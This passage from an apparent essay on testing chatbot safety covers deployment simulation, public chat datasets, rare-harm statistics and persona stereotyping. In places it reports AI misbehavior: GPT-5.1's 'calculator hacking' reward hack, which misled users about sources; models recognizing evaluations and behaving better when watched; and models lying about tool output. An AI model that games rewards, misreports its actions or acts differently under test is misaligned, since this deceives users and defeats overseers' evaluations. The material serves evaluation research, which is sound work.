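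Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, because those matter most for a launch decision. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast on eight of them. But this comparison favors the simulation, since the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times on all 11. A company deciding whether to launch knows only which behaviors the simulation predicts will change that much, not which ones actually will. Compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates, the GPT-5.4 forecasts predicted a change of at least 1.5 times for eight behaviors, and five of them moved in the predicted direction. The other three, including harassment, were predicted to become rarer but became more common.

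The simulation looks better when compared with OpenAI's existing tests, the sets of difficult real prompts described earlier. If a new model fails more of these prompts than the old one did, we would expect it to misbehave more often in use too. OpenAI had such tests for nine kinds of disallowed content, and over the three releases the real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

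Only a few kinds of content account for this wide gap. The difficult prompts missed six changes. Three concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Two concerned help with violent crime, and the sixth, which the simulation also missed, was a rise in sexual content. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of eight and the difficult prompts nine. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got seven of the nine directions right.

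To forecast actual rates from the difficult prompts, the team fitted a line for each kind of content to the results of only three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates for six of the nine (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

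The difficult prompts came from real users rather than invented ones, and none of these results compare the simulation with personas, so they are only indirect evidence about persona-based tests. The failure on extremism is the result most likely to apply to personas too, because a fixed set of hard cases, whether prompts or personas, can't show which model is worse once every model passes it.

### Where the errors came from

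A forecast can fail because users' conversations change after the release or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining error, apart from chance, came from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for the calculator behavior. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation errors arose mainly because their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

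There is some sign of improvement. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. This measures the realism of the simulation rather than the accuracy of a forecast, because it leaves out any change in what users ask. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but it couldn't check them fairly because the simulation had changed so much since then. The method's main attraction is that others can hold the developer to its forecasts, which becomes harder if the developer keeps changing the method.

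In the same report, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. It found two significant changes, a 40% rise in sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in disallowed replies on mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories at once. With ten categories, one such change would be expected by chance.

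Rates in real use also change while the model stays the same. For the typical behavior, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. They had sampled traffic from a long period and concluded that sampling the most recent traffic would probably have worked better.

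### Calculator hacking

The behavior OpenAI calls *calculator hacking* is the best argument for sampling real use, even though it also produced the worst forecast. GPT-5.1 would use its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training in a way its designers didn't intend. A single case does little harm, but it misleads the user about where an answer came from. In GPT-5.1, calculator hacking had the highest rate in the study of any behavior OpenAI classes as misaligned.

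Someone writing personas probably wouldn't have written one to catch calculator hacking, because nobody had described the problem yet and the people who triggered it were asking ordinary questions. Williams and colleagues found the behavior when they ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The old conversations contained no examples of calculator hacking, but the audit only needed them to contain requests that would trigger it in the new model.

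However, the audit took place after OpenAI knew about calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues describe it as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behavior. A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The team infers that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

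The audit needs only a few clear examples to show that a behavior occurs, but the forecast can estimate how often it occurs only if the browser tool works in the simulation as it does in the product.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces an early case in which Claude 3.7 correctly concluded that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already affected alignment evaluation results.

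To measure how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluation transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. The false alarms in real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

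These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked, but not that it notices during the test, so the team also searched the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation. Such remarks appeared in about 27% of transcripts from scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, compared with 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in replays. But most of that 27% comes from one large set of scenarios about sabotaging safety work, where the rate was 44%. Eight of the 15 sets had no such remarks, although GPT-5.2 had recognized nearly every transcript from them as a test when asked. It may have noticed without mentioning it, or it may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested.

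The comparison gives reason to suspect that models can recognize scripted persona scenarios as tests, but it doesn't show that they can. Its evaluations were coding tasks, competition mathematics, technical questions and scenarios about scheming or cheating, and none was a conversation with an invented person in distress. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and a message about skipping meals has neither. But a simulated user who writes tidy paragraphs and steers every turn back to the dangerous subject may be easy to spot for other reasons. Testers could check this fairly easily by mixing their transcripts with real ones and asking a model to pick out the tests.

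If models do recognize persona-based tests, good results become less trustworthy than bad ones. A chatbot that helps a persona plan a fast despite suspecting a test is unlikely to be more careful with a real user. A perfect score is less reassuring, because the chatbot may have been more careful than it would be with real users. Bad results can also mislead, however, because a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing around it is real, a possibility OpenAI raises in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

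Replays are harder to disguise when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and query servers hundreds of times in one task, and those files and servers have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an untested model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could also consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

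The same approach worked less well for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is inexact because that traffic came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. The difference was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so awareness probably doesn't explain Astra's better result, unless Astra was aware of being tested without mentioning it in its reasoning.

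In ordinary chat, all three measures of awareness were slightly lower in the replays than in real traffic, which is odd for a simulation. A possible explanation, given in a reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this may happen less often in a simulation.

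### Who is missing from the sample

As in the GPT-5.6 forecasts, the 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history, and, because of technical limitations, conversations with file attachments. They also excluded OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and all use through the API, on which other companies build their products. They studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

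Several of these gaps are likely to affect vulnerable users in particular. People who want to talk about an addiction or suicidal thoughts can stay out of the sample by using Temporary Chats or by refusing the use of their data. The sample also excludes everyone who uses a companion or therapy app that runs on an OpenAI model through the API, and anyone who uploads a blood test and asks what it means.

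The resulting error depends on the size of the missing part and how much its failure rate differs from the rest. For example, if a fifth of all conversations fell outside the sample and failures were five times as common in them, the true overall rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times the measured rate. That is larger than the typical forecast error, a factor of 1.5. Checking the forecasts after release wouldn't reveal it, because OpenAI measures the real rate in the same filtered traffic.

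To protect privacy, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details before the analysis, and it published only overall rates. The study therefore gives no failure rate for groups such as 15-year-olds or people who write to ChatGPT every night, and it doesn't report how many different people received a harmful reply.

Earlier traffic also lacks new users and new habits, such as the kinds of conversation a new feature can attract. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

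### Public conversations as a substitute

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked users to agree to have their anonymized chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

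WildChat did better than its age would suggest. Predictions from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent traffic. They correctly identified which of two models would perform better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new model is slightly safer.

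Individual estimates also vary widely around the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, which means they were up to about 11 times too high or too low. If the WildChat estimate for a failure were 10 in 100,000 replies, the real rate might be anything from about 1 to about 110 in 100,000.

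Errors were largest for six behaviors typical of models working with tools, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put these errors at about 37 times those for the other behaviors. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misaligned behaviors, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. It does make sense that the errors were larger for these six, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

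Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. Without this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat's main weakness for questions about vulnerable users may be how its creators recruited people, since everyone in it agreed to let strangers read what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll expected such chats to underrepresent sensitive uses, and their good average results don't show whether WildChat is adequate for the conversations people would least like to publish. Measuring its accuracy required OpenAI's private data, so an outsider couldn't have done it, and the results apply to OpenAI's models. WildChat also ranks models from several companies in much the same order as Petri, a tool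 that generates artificial test conversations, but agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with real use.

### Panels that represent people

A traffic sample can't represent the general public, so an evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot serves a country's population has to recruit people to talk to it. For the PRISM dataset in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States designed to match the census, and recorded 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated the replies, and the researchers linked the ratings to each participant's detailed profile.

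OpenAI's anonymized traffic lacks that link. With that link, researchers can check whether older women rate a model's replies lower than young men do, and can adjust the results if one group is too small in the sample. They can also include people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, who almost never appear in a traffic sample.

This kind of panel represents people better than it represents their use of AI. Kirk and co-authors asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, so the mix of topics reflects the researchers' instructions. Participants knew that researchers would read everything, which probably discouraged them from sharing the kinds of private matters that are also rare in WildChat. Ratings measure what people liked, which can differ from what was safe for them. For example, a user in a manic episode may highly rate a reply that encourages the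 episode.

Panel size is also a problem when the users of interest are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a panel of 1,500 typical ChatGPT users would include about one such person.

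## Can a few personas or a random sample catch rare, severe harms?

A few personas can catch a harm that occurs in one conversation in ten million if their designers suspected it. A random sample can catch harms that nobody suspected, but only if they are common enough to appear in it. Both methods will probably miss a harm that is rare and unexpected.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, and an evaluator reads n conversations drawn independently. The chance that any one of them goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

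1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fraction p of conversations contain a failure, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none is about (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)^n has to be 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3, so the evaluator needs about 3/p conversations. Likewise, an evaluator who reads n conversations and finds no failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

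Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if its true rate is about 0.003%. A failure seen once in their sample has an observed rate of 0.001%, but a failure with a true rate of 0.001% would have had a 37% chance of never appearing.

OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 600,000 messages. OpenAI also acknowledges that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula, such a run would miss the failure about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30 million conversations.

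All of this assumes that each conversation is drawn separately from the population, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, 24 of the 60 prompts produced no harmful response in 20 tries each. By the same 95% standard, any one of those prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 14%.

### The right persona and the wrong one

In the earlier example of a chatbot with two groups of users, vulnerable users made up 2% of conversations and the chatbot failed them 10% of the time. It failed ordinary users 0.1% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.298%. The formula gives the chance that each of these tests would find nothing wrong:

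| Test | Chance of missing every failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random conversations | 5% |
| 50 random conversations | 86% |
| 50 conversations with a vulnerable persona | 0.5% |
| 50 conversations with an ordinary persona | 95% |

Fifty conversations with the right persona are more likely to reveal a failure than 1,000 random ones, but fifty with the wrong persona are almost useless. Designers need only about a 10% chance of having picked the right persona to do as well as 50 random conversations, but about a 95% chance to do as well as 1,000. Personas therefore make sense when each conversation is expensive, as when clinicians have to read it, and less sense when software can replay and grade a thousand conversations cheaply.

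Personas do better relative to a random sample as the vulnerable group gets smaller. Suppose vulnerable users made up only 0.01% of conversations and the chatbot never failed anyone else. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss every failure 99% of the time, and 300,000 would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing one. Fifty conversations with the right persona would still miss every failure only 0.5% of the time, because the test doesn't depend on how common such users are.

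The right persona also needs the right scenario, since Replika failed depressed personas often in one scenario and never in another.

### When testing by subgroup beats random testing

Software engineers have studied a very similar problem since the 1970s. In *partition testing*, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try some from each. In *random testing*, they draw inputs from the whole range. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the debate over these methods to two classic books. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

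In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulation to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides inputs into groups and samples each one. They gave each group a 2% chance of failing almost always; otherwise, it failed less than 5% of the time. Thirty-two random tests were enough to match the average success of partition testing with one input from each of 25 groups. Dividing inputs into groups takes work, so random testing could easily find a fault with less effort.

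Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they varied the numbers to see whether it held. In every variation of the original model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing. A simpler model helps explain why. Suppose there are 50 equally common groups and the program fails on one input in a thousand, with all the failures in one group. That group has a failure rate of 5%, so testing every group once finds a failure 5% of the time. Fifty random tests do so 4.9% of the time. Covering every group barely improves on random testing here because 49 of the 50 tests go to groups that never fail.

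Hamlet and Taylor then modeled groups that ordinary use almost never reaches, which is closer to the problem of rare harms. When these hidden groups failed 10% of the time, partition testing found a failure 88% of the time, while random testing with the same number of tests would have found one about 0.025% of the time. When the hidden groups never failed, partition testing found a failure 0.005% of the time, about a fifth as often as random testing. The possible gain was thousands of times larger than the possible loss, though the loss applies whenever the tester's suspicions are wrong. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it concentrates tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to code written by inexperienced programmers, code with a history of failure, and code that makes its designers uneasy.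 Persona designers do much the same when they start from court cases and clinicians' worries.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. This is because the chance of missing every failure is the product of each group's chance of passing. For a given average failure rate, that product is largest when all groups fail equally often, and the two methods then perform the same. Any difference in failure rates between the groups makes a miss less likely.

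That guarantee no longer holds when groups of users differ in size, as they usually do. Suppose an evaluator of the two-group chatbot runs 25 conversations with each group. If the failures are mostly with vulnerable users, as in the example, this test finds at least one failure 93% of the time, compared with 14% for 50 random conversations. But if the same overall number of failures all involved ordinary users, the even split would find one only about 7% of the time, half as often as random sampling. Giving the group with the failures an even smaller share of the tests would make the loss greater.

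According to Chen and colleagues, testing each group in proportion to its size rules out that loss. Under certain conditions, this is the only form of partition testing that does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are. But it also gives up most of the advantage over random testing. In the example, vulnerable users would get one of the 50 conversations, and the chance of missing every failure would fall only from 86.1% to 85.7%. To catch rare harms efficiently, an evaluator has to test some groups more heavily than their size warrants. Williams and colleagues propose adding this to Deployment Simulation in the future, with a correction for the resulting bias.

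### What a clean result is worth

Hamlet and Taylor emphasize that finding failures and measuring reliability require different tests. Strange inputs are good for provoking failures, but passing them is weak evidence that a system is reliable in daily use. If a program passes one test from each of 100 groups of inputs, the tester can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester would need it to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from ordinary use.

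A perfect score on a persona-based test has similar limits. To be 95% confident that a chatbot meets the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% standard for detecting crisis disclosures, testers would need it to detect about 60 disclosures in a row without a miss. Even 100 in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. Both results would apply only to disclosures like the ones in the test.

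Finding more failures doesn't necessarily make a system safer either. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable a program is after its developers fix the failures found. In some cases, the method that found the most failures led to a less reliable program, because it found trivial problems that users would rarely encounter. Random testing tends to find the most common failures first, so fixing them improves reliability more. The number of failures a persona-based test finds may therefore be a poor measure of its usefulness.

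But Frankl and colleagues deliberately left severity out of their model and judged a bug's importance by how often it causes a failure. A chatbot that encourages one suicidal user in a million to act may matter more than one that gets thousands of dates wrong. Hamlet and Taylor considered partition testing "the only way to attack" catastrophic failures, since ordinary use might reveal such a failure only when it was too late. OpenAI similarly says of its own sampling method that the rarest failures still require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

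### Detailed personas match few people

Designers add details to make a persona believable, but each detail excludes people. If five traits are independent and each applies to 30% of the population, only 0.24% of people (0.3^5) have all five. With ten such traits, the share is about six in a million.

Real traits are not independent, so Chapman, Love and colleagues measured the effect in survey data in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information* (2008). They used six market-research surveys, five about consumers and one about information technology administrators, with 268 to 10,307 respondents each. From each survey, they generated 10,000 random descriptions that combined 2 to 11 answers, then counted how many respondents matched every answer in a description. They chose common answers more often than rare ones to avoid exaggerating the problem.

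The share of respondents who matched a description fell quickly as the number of traits in it rose. To be generous to personas, Chapman and colleagues looked at the 99th percentile, the description that matched more people than 99% of the others. With nine or more traits, even this description matched nobody in five of the six surveys. With seven or more, it matched over 0.3% of respondents only in the survey of administrators, who presumably have more in common than consumers do.

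The smaller surveys could easily miss people who fit a rare description. In a survey of 268 people, one person is 0.37%, so a description that fits one consumer in a thousand would usually match nobody. The descriptions were also random, and Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully designed persona might match more people. If being poor, isolated and out of work often go together, people with all three traits will be more common than multiplying the separate rates suggests. They recommend that designers who claim a persona describes real people check how many have the whole combination of traits, since checking each trait separately can't show this.

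The usual reply is that a persona can be useful even if it matches few people. Chapman and colleagues leave open whether personas that describe nobody can still help designers, and an earlier critique, Chapman and Milham (2006), also sets aside their use as inspiration. The reply can be stronger in safety testing, because a persona can represent a *mechanism* of harm, meaning the features of the user and the situation that cause the system to fail. Suppose a persona has five independent traits, each true of 30% of users, but only one of them makes the chatbot fail. The failure could then affect 30% of users, over 100 times as many as match the whole description.

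Some evidence from companion apps fits this account. Replika tended to support risky plans from personas with quite different problems, and a user's age or home town probably makes little difference to this kind of failure. Other failures depend on a combination of traits, such as the pairings of diagnosis and intent that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested.

Testers can find out which details matter by removing or changing them one at a time and rerunning the scenario. Without that step, the mechanism is only a guess based on one invented person. Even when the mechanism is well established, someone has to look for it in real use to learn how many conversations it affects.

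### How a tiny share becomes many people

Even a very small percentage of users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* combined these estimates with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month. That gives about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

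OpenAI's estimate doesn't show that the 560,000 users were turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, although Windows Central describes them that way. Someone who is manic may be asking for help with a business plan. Tests using a persona that opens by describing its symptoms would miss such a user, while a traffic sample could include the conversation without the judge noticing anything wrong.

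The estimates are also uncertain because even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when a condition is rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.035% of users without signs of psychosis or mania, half of the 560,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Missed cases would instead raise the true number. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods and its users' behavior changed.

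Even if the estimates are only roughly right, they show how large a random sample would have to be. An evaluator would need around 86,000 weekly users to include about 60 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 40,000 to include 60 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT seriously failed 1% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 5,600 people, but only seven in every million users. A random sample of 100,000 users would have about a 50% chance of including none of them.

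A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford a larger sample, but an outside evaluator usually can't get one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The detection formula counts each conversation as a pass or a failure, so it leaves out how likely the model was to fail. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request today and answer the same request tomorrow, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior in response. A query that never produces the behavior in ten tries might have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters when a deployed model answers billions of queries a day.

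Most of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a harmful response, and the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries elicits a harmful response once in a million tries (10^−6), and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in a thousand (10^−3). The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −1.5 for 10,000 queries and −0.75 for 100,000, or rates of about 3% and 18%. An evaluator could then predict from 1,000 harmless responses that one of the next 100,000 queries would probably be a serious problem.

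Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one query in n. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. They estimate the power from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

To check the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about how to make each one. Using several Claude models, they forecast the risk of the worst query in sets of up to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the most dangerous ones.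 Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

These results mostly concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can calculate without generating any text. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that signaled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would elicit that keyword more than half the time. But this took at least a million responses, so the method reduces the number of queries needed much more than the amount of computing.

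The method could make both kinds of test more sensitive. Evaluators could apply it to replayed traffic, and Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use. Evaluators could also apply it to persona-based tests by running each opening message many times and recording how close the chatbot comes to failing. The forecast would then cover a much larger number of similar messages, but not real users in general, because the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If no persona is manic, for example, the forecast won't account for manic users.

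Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when that assumption fails, for example when users change their requests in response to the model's answers. They studied single queries and multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. When a chatbot reinforces a delusion over several weeks, there is no single query whose probability an evaluator could measure.

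## Do personas stereotype the people they stand for?

A persona can reveal a rare harm only if it behaves like the people at risk, and personas can fail to represent a group in several ways. A *stereotype* is a false or exaggerated trait, such as an elderly user who can't work a phone. *Flattening* is too little variety within a group, so that every depressed user sounds the same. *Omission* means nobody wrote a persona for the group. Designers argued about these faults long before language models could play users. Models seem to make stereotypes and flattening worse, and basing personas on real people reduces these faults but doesn't remove them. Population samples have a related problem, because an average can hide a small group.

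### False alarms and missed failures

Stereotyped personas can make a chatbot look worse than it is. Replika's failures with severely ill personas, for example, may be rarer among people with milder symptoms. But stereotyped personas can also make a test too easy. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users who keep announcing who they are, with lines like "As a teacher, I...". A persona that opens by declaring an eating disorder gives the chatbot a warning that many real users wouldn't give. If the chatbot responds carefully, the tester still doesn't know how it would treat someone who only asks how to get out of dinner.

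Bao and colleagues penalize simulated users both for showing too little of their persona and for showing too much. They measure how easily a search program can match a persona's description to the right conversation, and compare the result with the same measure for conversations between people. Those people were also playing assigned personas, which is a weakness of the baseline.

Flattening makes a test's result depend on luck. Suppose depressed users hint at their plans in ten equally common ways, and the chatbot fails with one of them. Its true failure rate is 10%, and 100 varied conversations would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the simulated user uses only three of the ten ways, chosen at random, the test has a 70% chance of finding nothing, however many conversations the tester runs. Otherwise, the measured failure rate will be about 33%. The test is even more likely to miss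 the problem if the chatbot fails with an unusual hint, because models tend to produce typical answers.

Leaving a group out of the personas guarantees that the test will miss any failure specific to that group. Testers sometimes accept this to avoid a stereotype. For this reason, the personas in VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, have no race. That was a reasonable precaution, but the test can't show whether a chatbot responds differently to a suicidal user who mentions being Black.

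### The debate in design research

Turner and Turner (2011), in *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, argue that stereotypes are deeply ingrained. People use stereotypes to save mental effort, and a persona is meant to save designers effort in much the same way. Turner and Turner conclude that stereotyping is "almost inevitable" and that the evidence for methods of preventing it is "patchy at best".

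Turner and Turner asked 42 male students in one of their classes to design an iPhone app for women, and almost all of them imagined successful, busy, attractive women in their mid-twenties. A year later, 51 students in another class could choose any kind of user, and 78.4% of their personas were men, close to the 75% of British iPhone users who were male. The ages they chose were also about right, which Turner and Turner take as a sign that stereotypes can be accurate.

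This is weaker support for stereotypes than it looks. The second class mostly described young, sociable people who probably resembled the students, and in 2009 such people happened to buy iPhones. A set of personas can also contain the right proportion of women while describing every woman as the first class did.

The case for personas is that designers make assumptions about users anyway. In *Personas*, Pruitt and Grudin (2003) drew on three years of using the method at Microsoft and found that development teams that lacked personas routinely made decisions without recognizing their assumptions about who would use the product. Writing a persona records those assumptions so that colleagues can object to them. Their personas had footnotes linking each trait to research where possible, and staff checked the details by visiting real users who broadly matched a persona. However, Pruitt and Grudin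 had not formally measured whether any of this improved the products.

Writing down a stereotype doesn't make it accurate, but it gives someone the chance to correct it. That person has to know the group, because a familiar stereotype can seem convincing to everyone else. Marsden and Pröbster (2019), in *Personas and Identity*, warn that oversimplified personas can feel authentic because they match the images designers already have. If so, asking colleagues whether a persona is believable is a poor test for stereotypes.

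Designers can also change what a persona emphasizes. Hill, Haag and colleagues (2017), in *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping*, studied a persona called Abby, whose main traits describe how she uses software, such as avoiding risk and hesitating to experiment with unfamiliar features. Research had found these traits to be more common among women. Some of the 86 participants saw one photograph of Abby, and others saw four photographs of different people, including a man. The extra photographs led participants to consider a wider range of genders without reducing their engagement with the persona. Teams at three American companies had already used personas of this kind to evaluate features of their own software, and found gender-inclusiveness problems in 25% of those features. A persona based on a documented difference in behavior can therefore be useful even though it generalizes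 about a group.

### When a language model writes or plays the persona

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early measure of caricature. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of person, including a conservative, an 80-year-old and a nonbinary person, with 100 responses for each combination of persona and topic. A response is a caricature if a program can distinguish it from those of an unspecified "person" and if it exaggerates what sets the persona apart. They measured exaggeration on a scale between two reference points:

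exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s(anyone on topic)) / (s(persona with no topic) − s(anyone on topic)).

The score s is the text's average similarity to language typical of the persona rather than of the topic. A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it writes as though there were no topic. When GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about computers, for example, it focused on identity and activism.

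In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The measure misses some stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, yet with no topic assigned it wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner. Newer models have replaced the GPT-4 of 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, which is the most useful finding for testers. "Health" produced the most, and caricature fell as Cheng and colleagues made the topic more specific. A scenario built around a specific question about a specific medicine may therefore reduce caricature in the simulated user.

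A model can also misrepresent a group by sounding like an outsider imitating its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They expected to find it because online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, so phrases such as "a blind person" often come from people outside the group. They collected answers from 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities. Some participants spoke for their own group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions.

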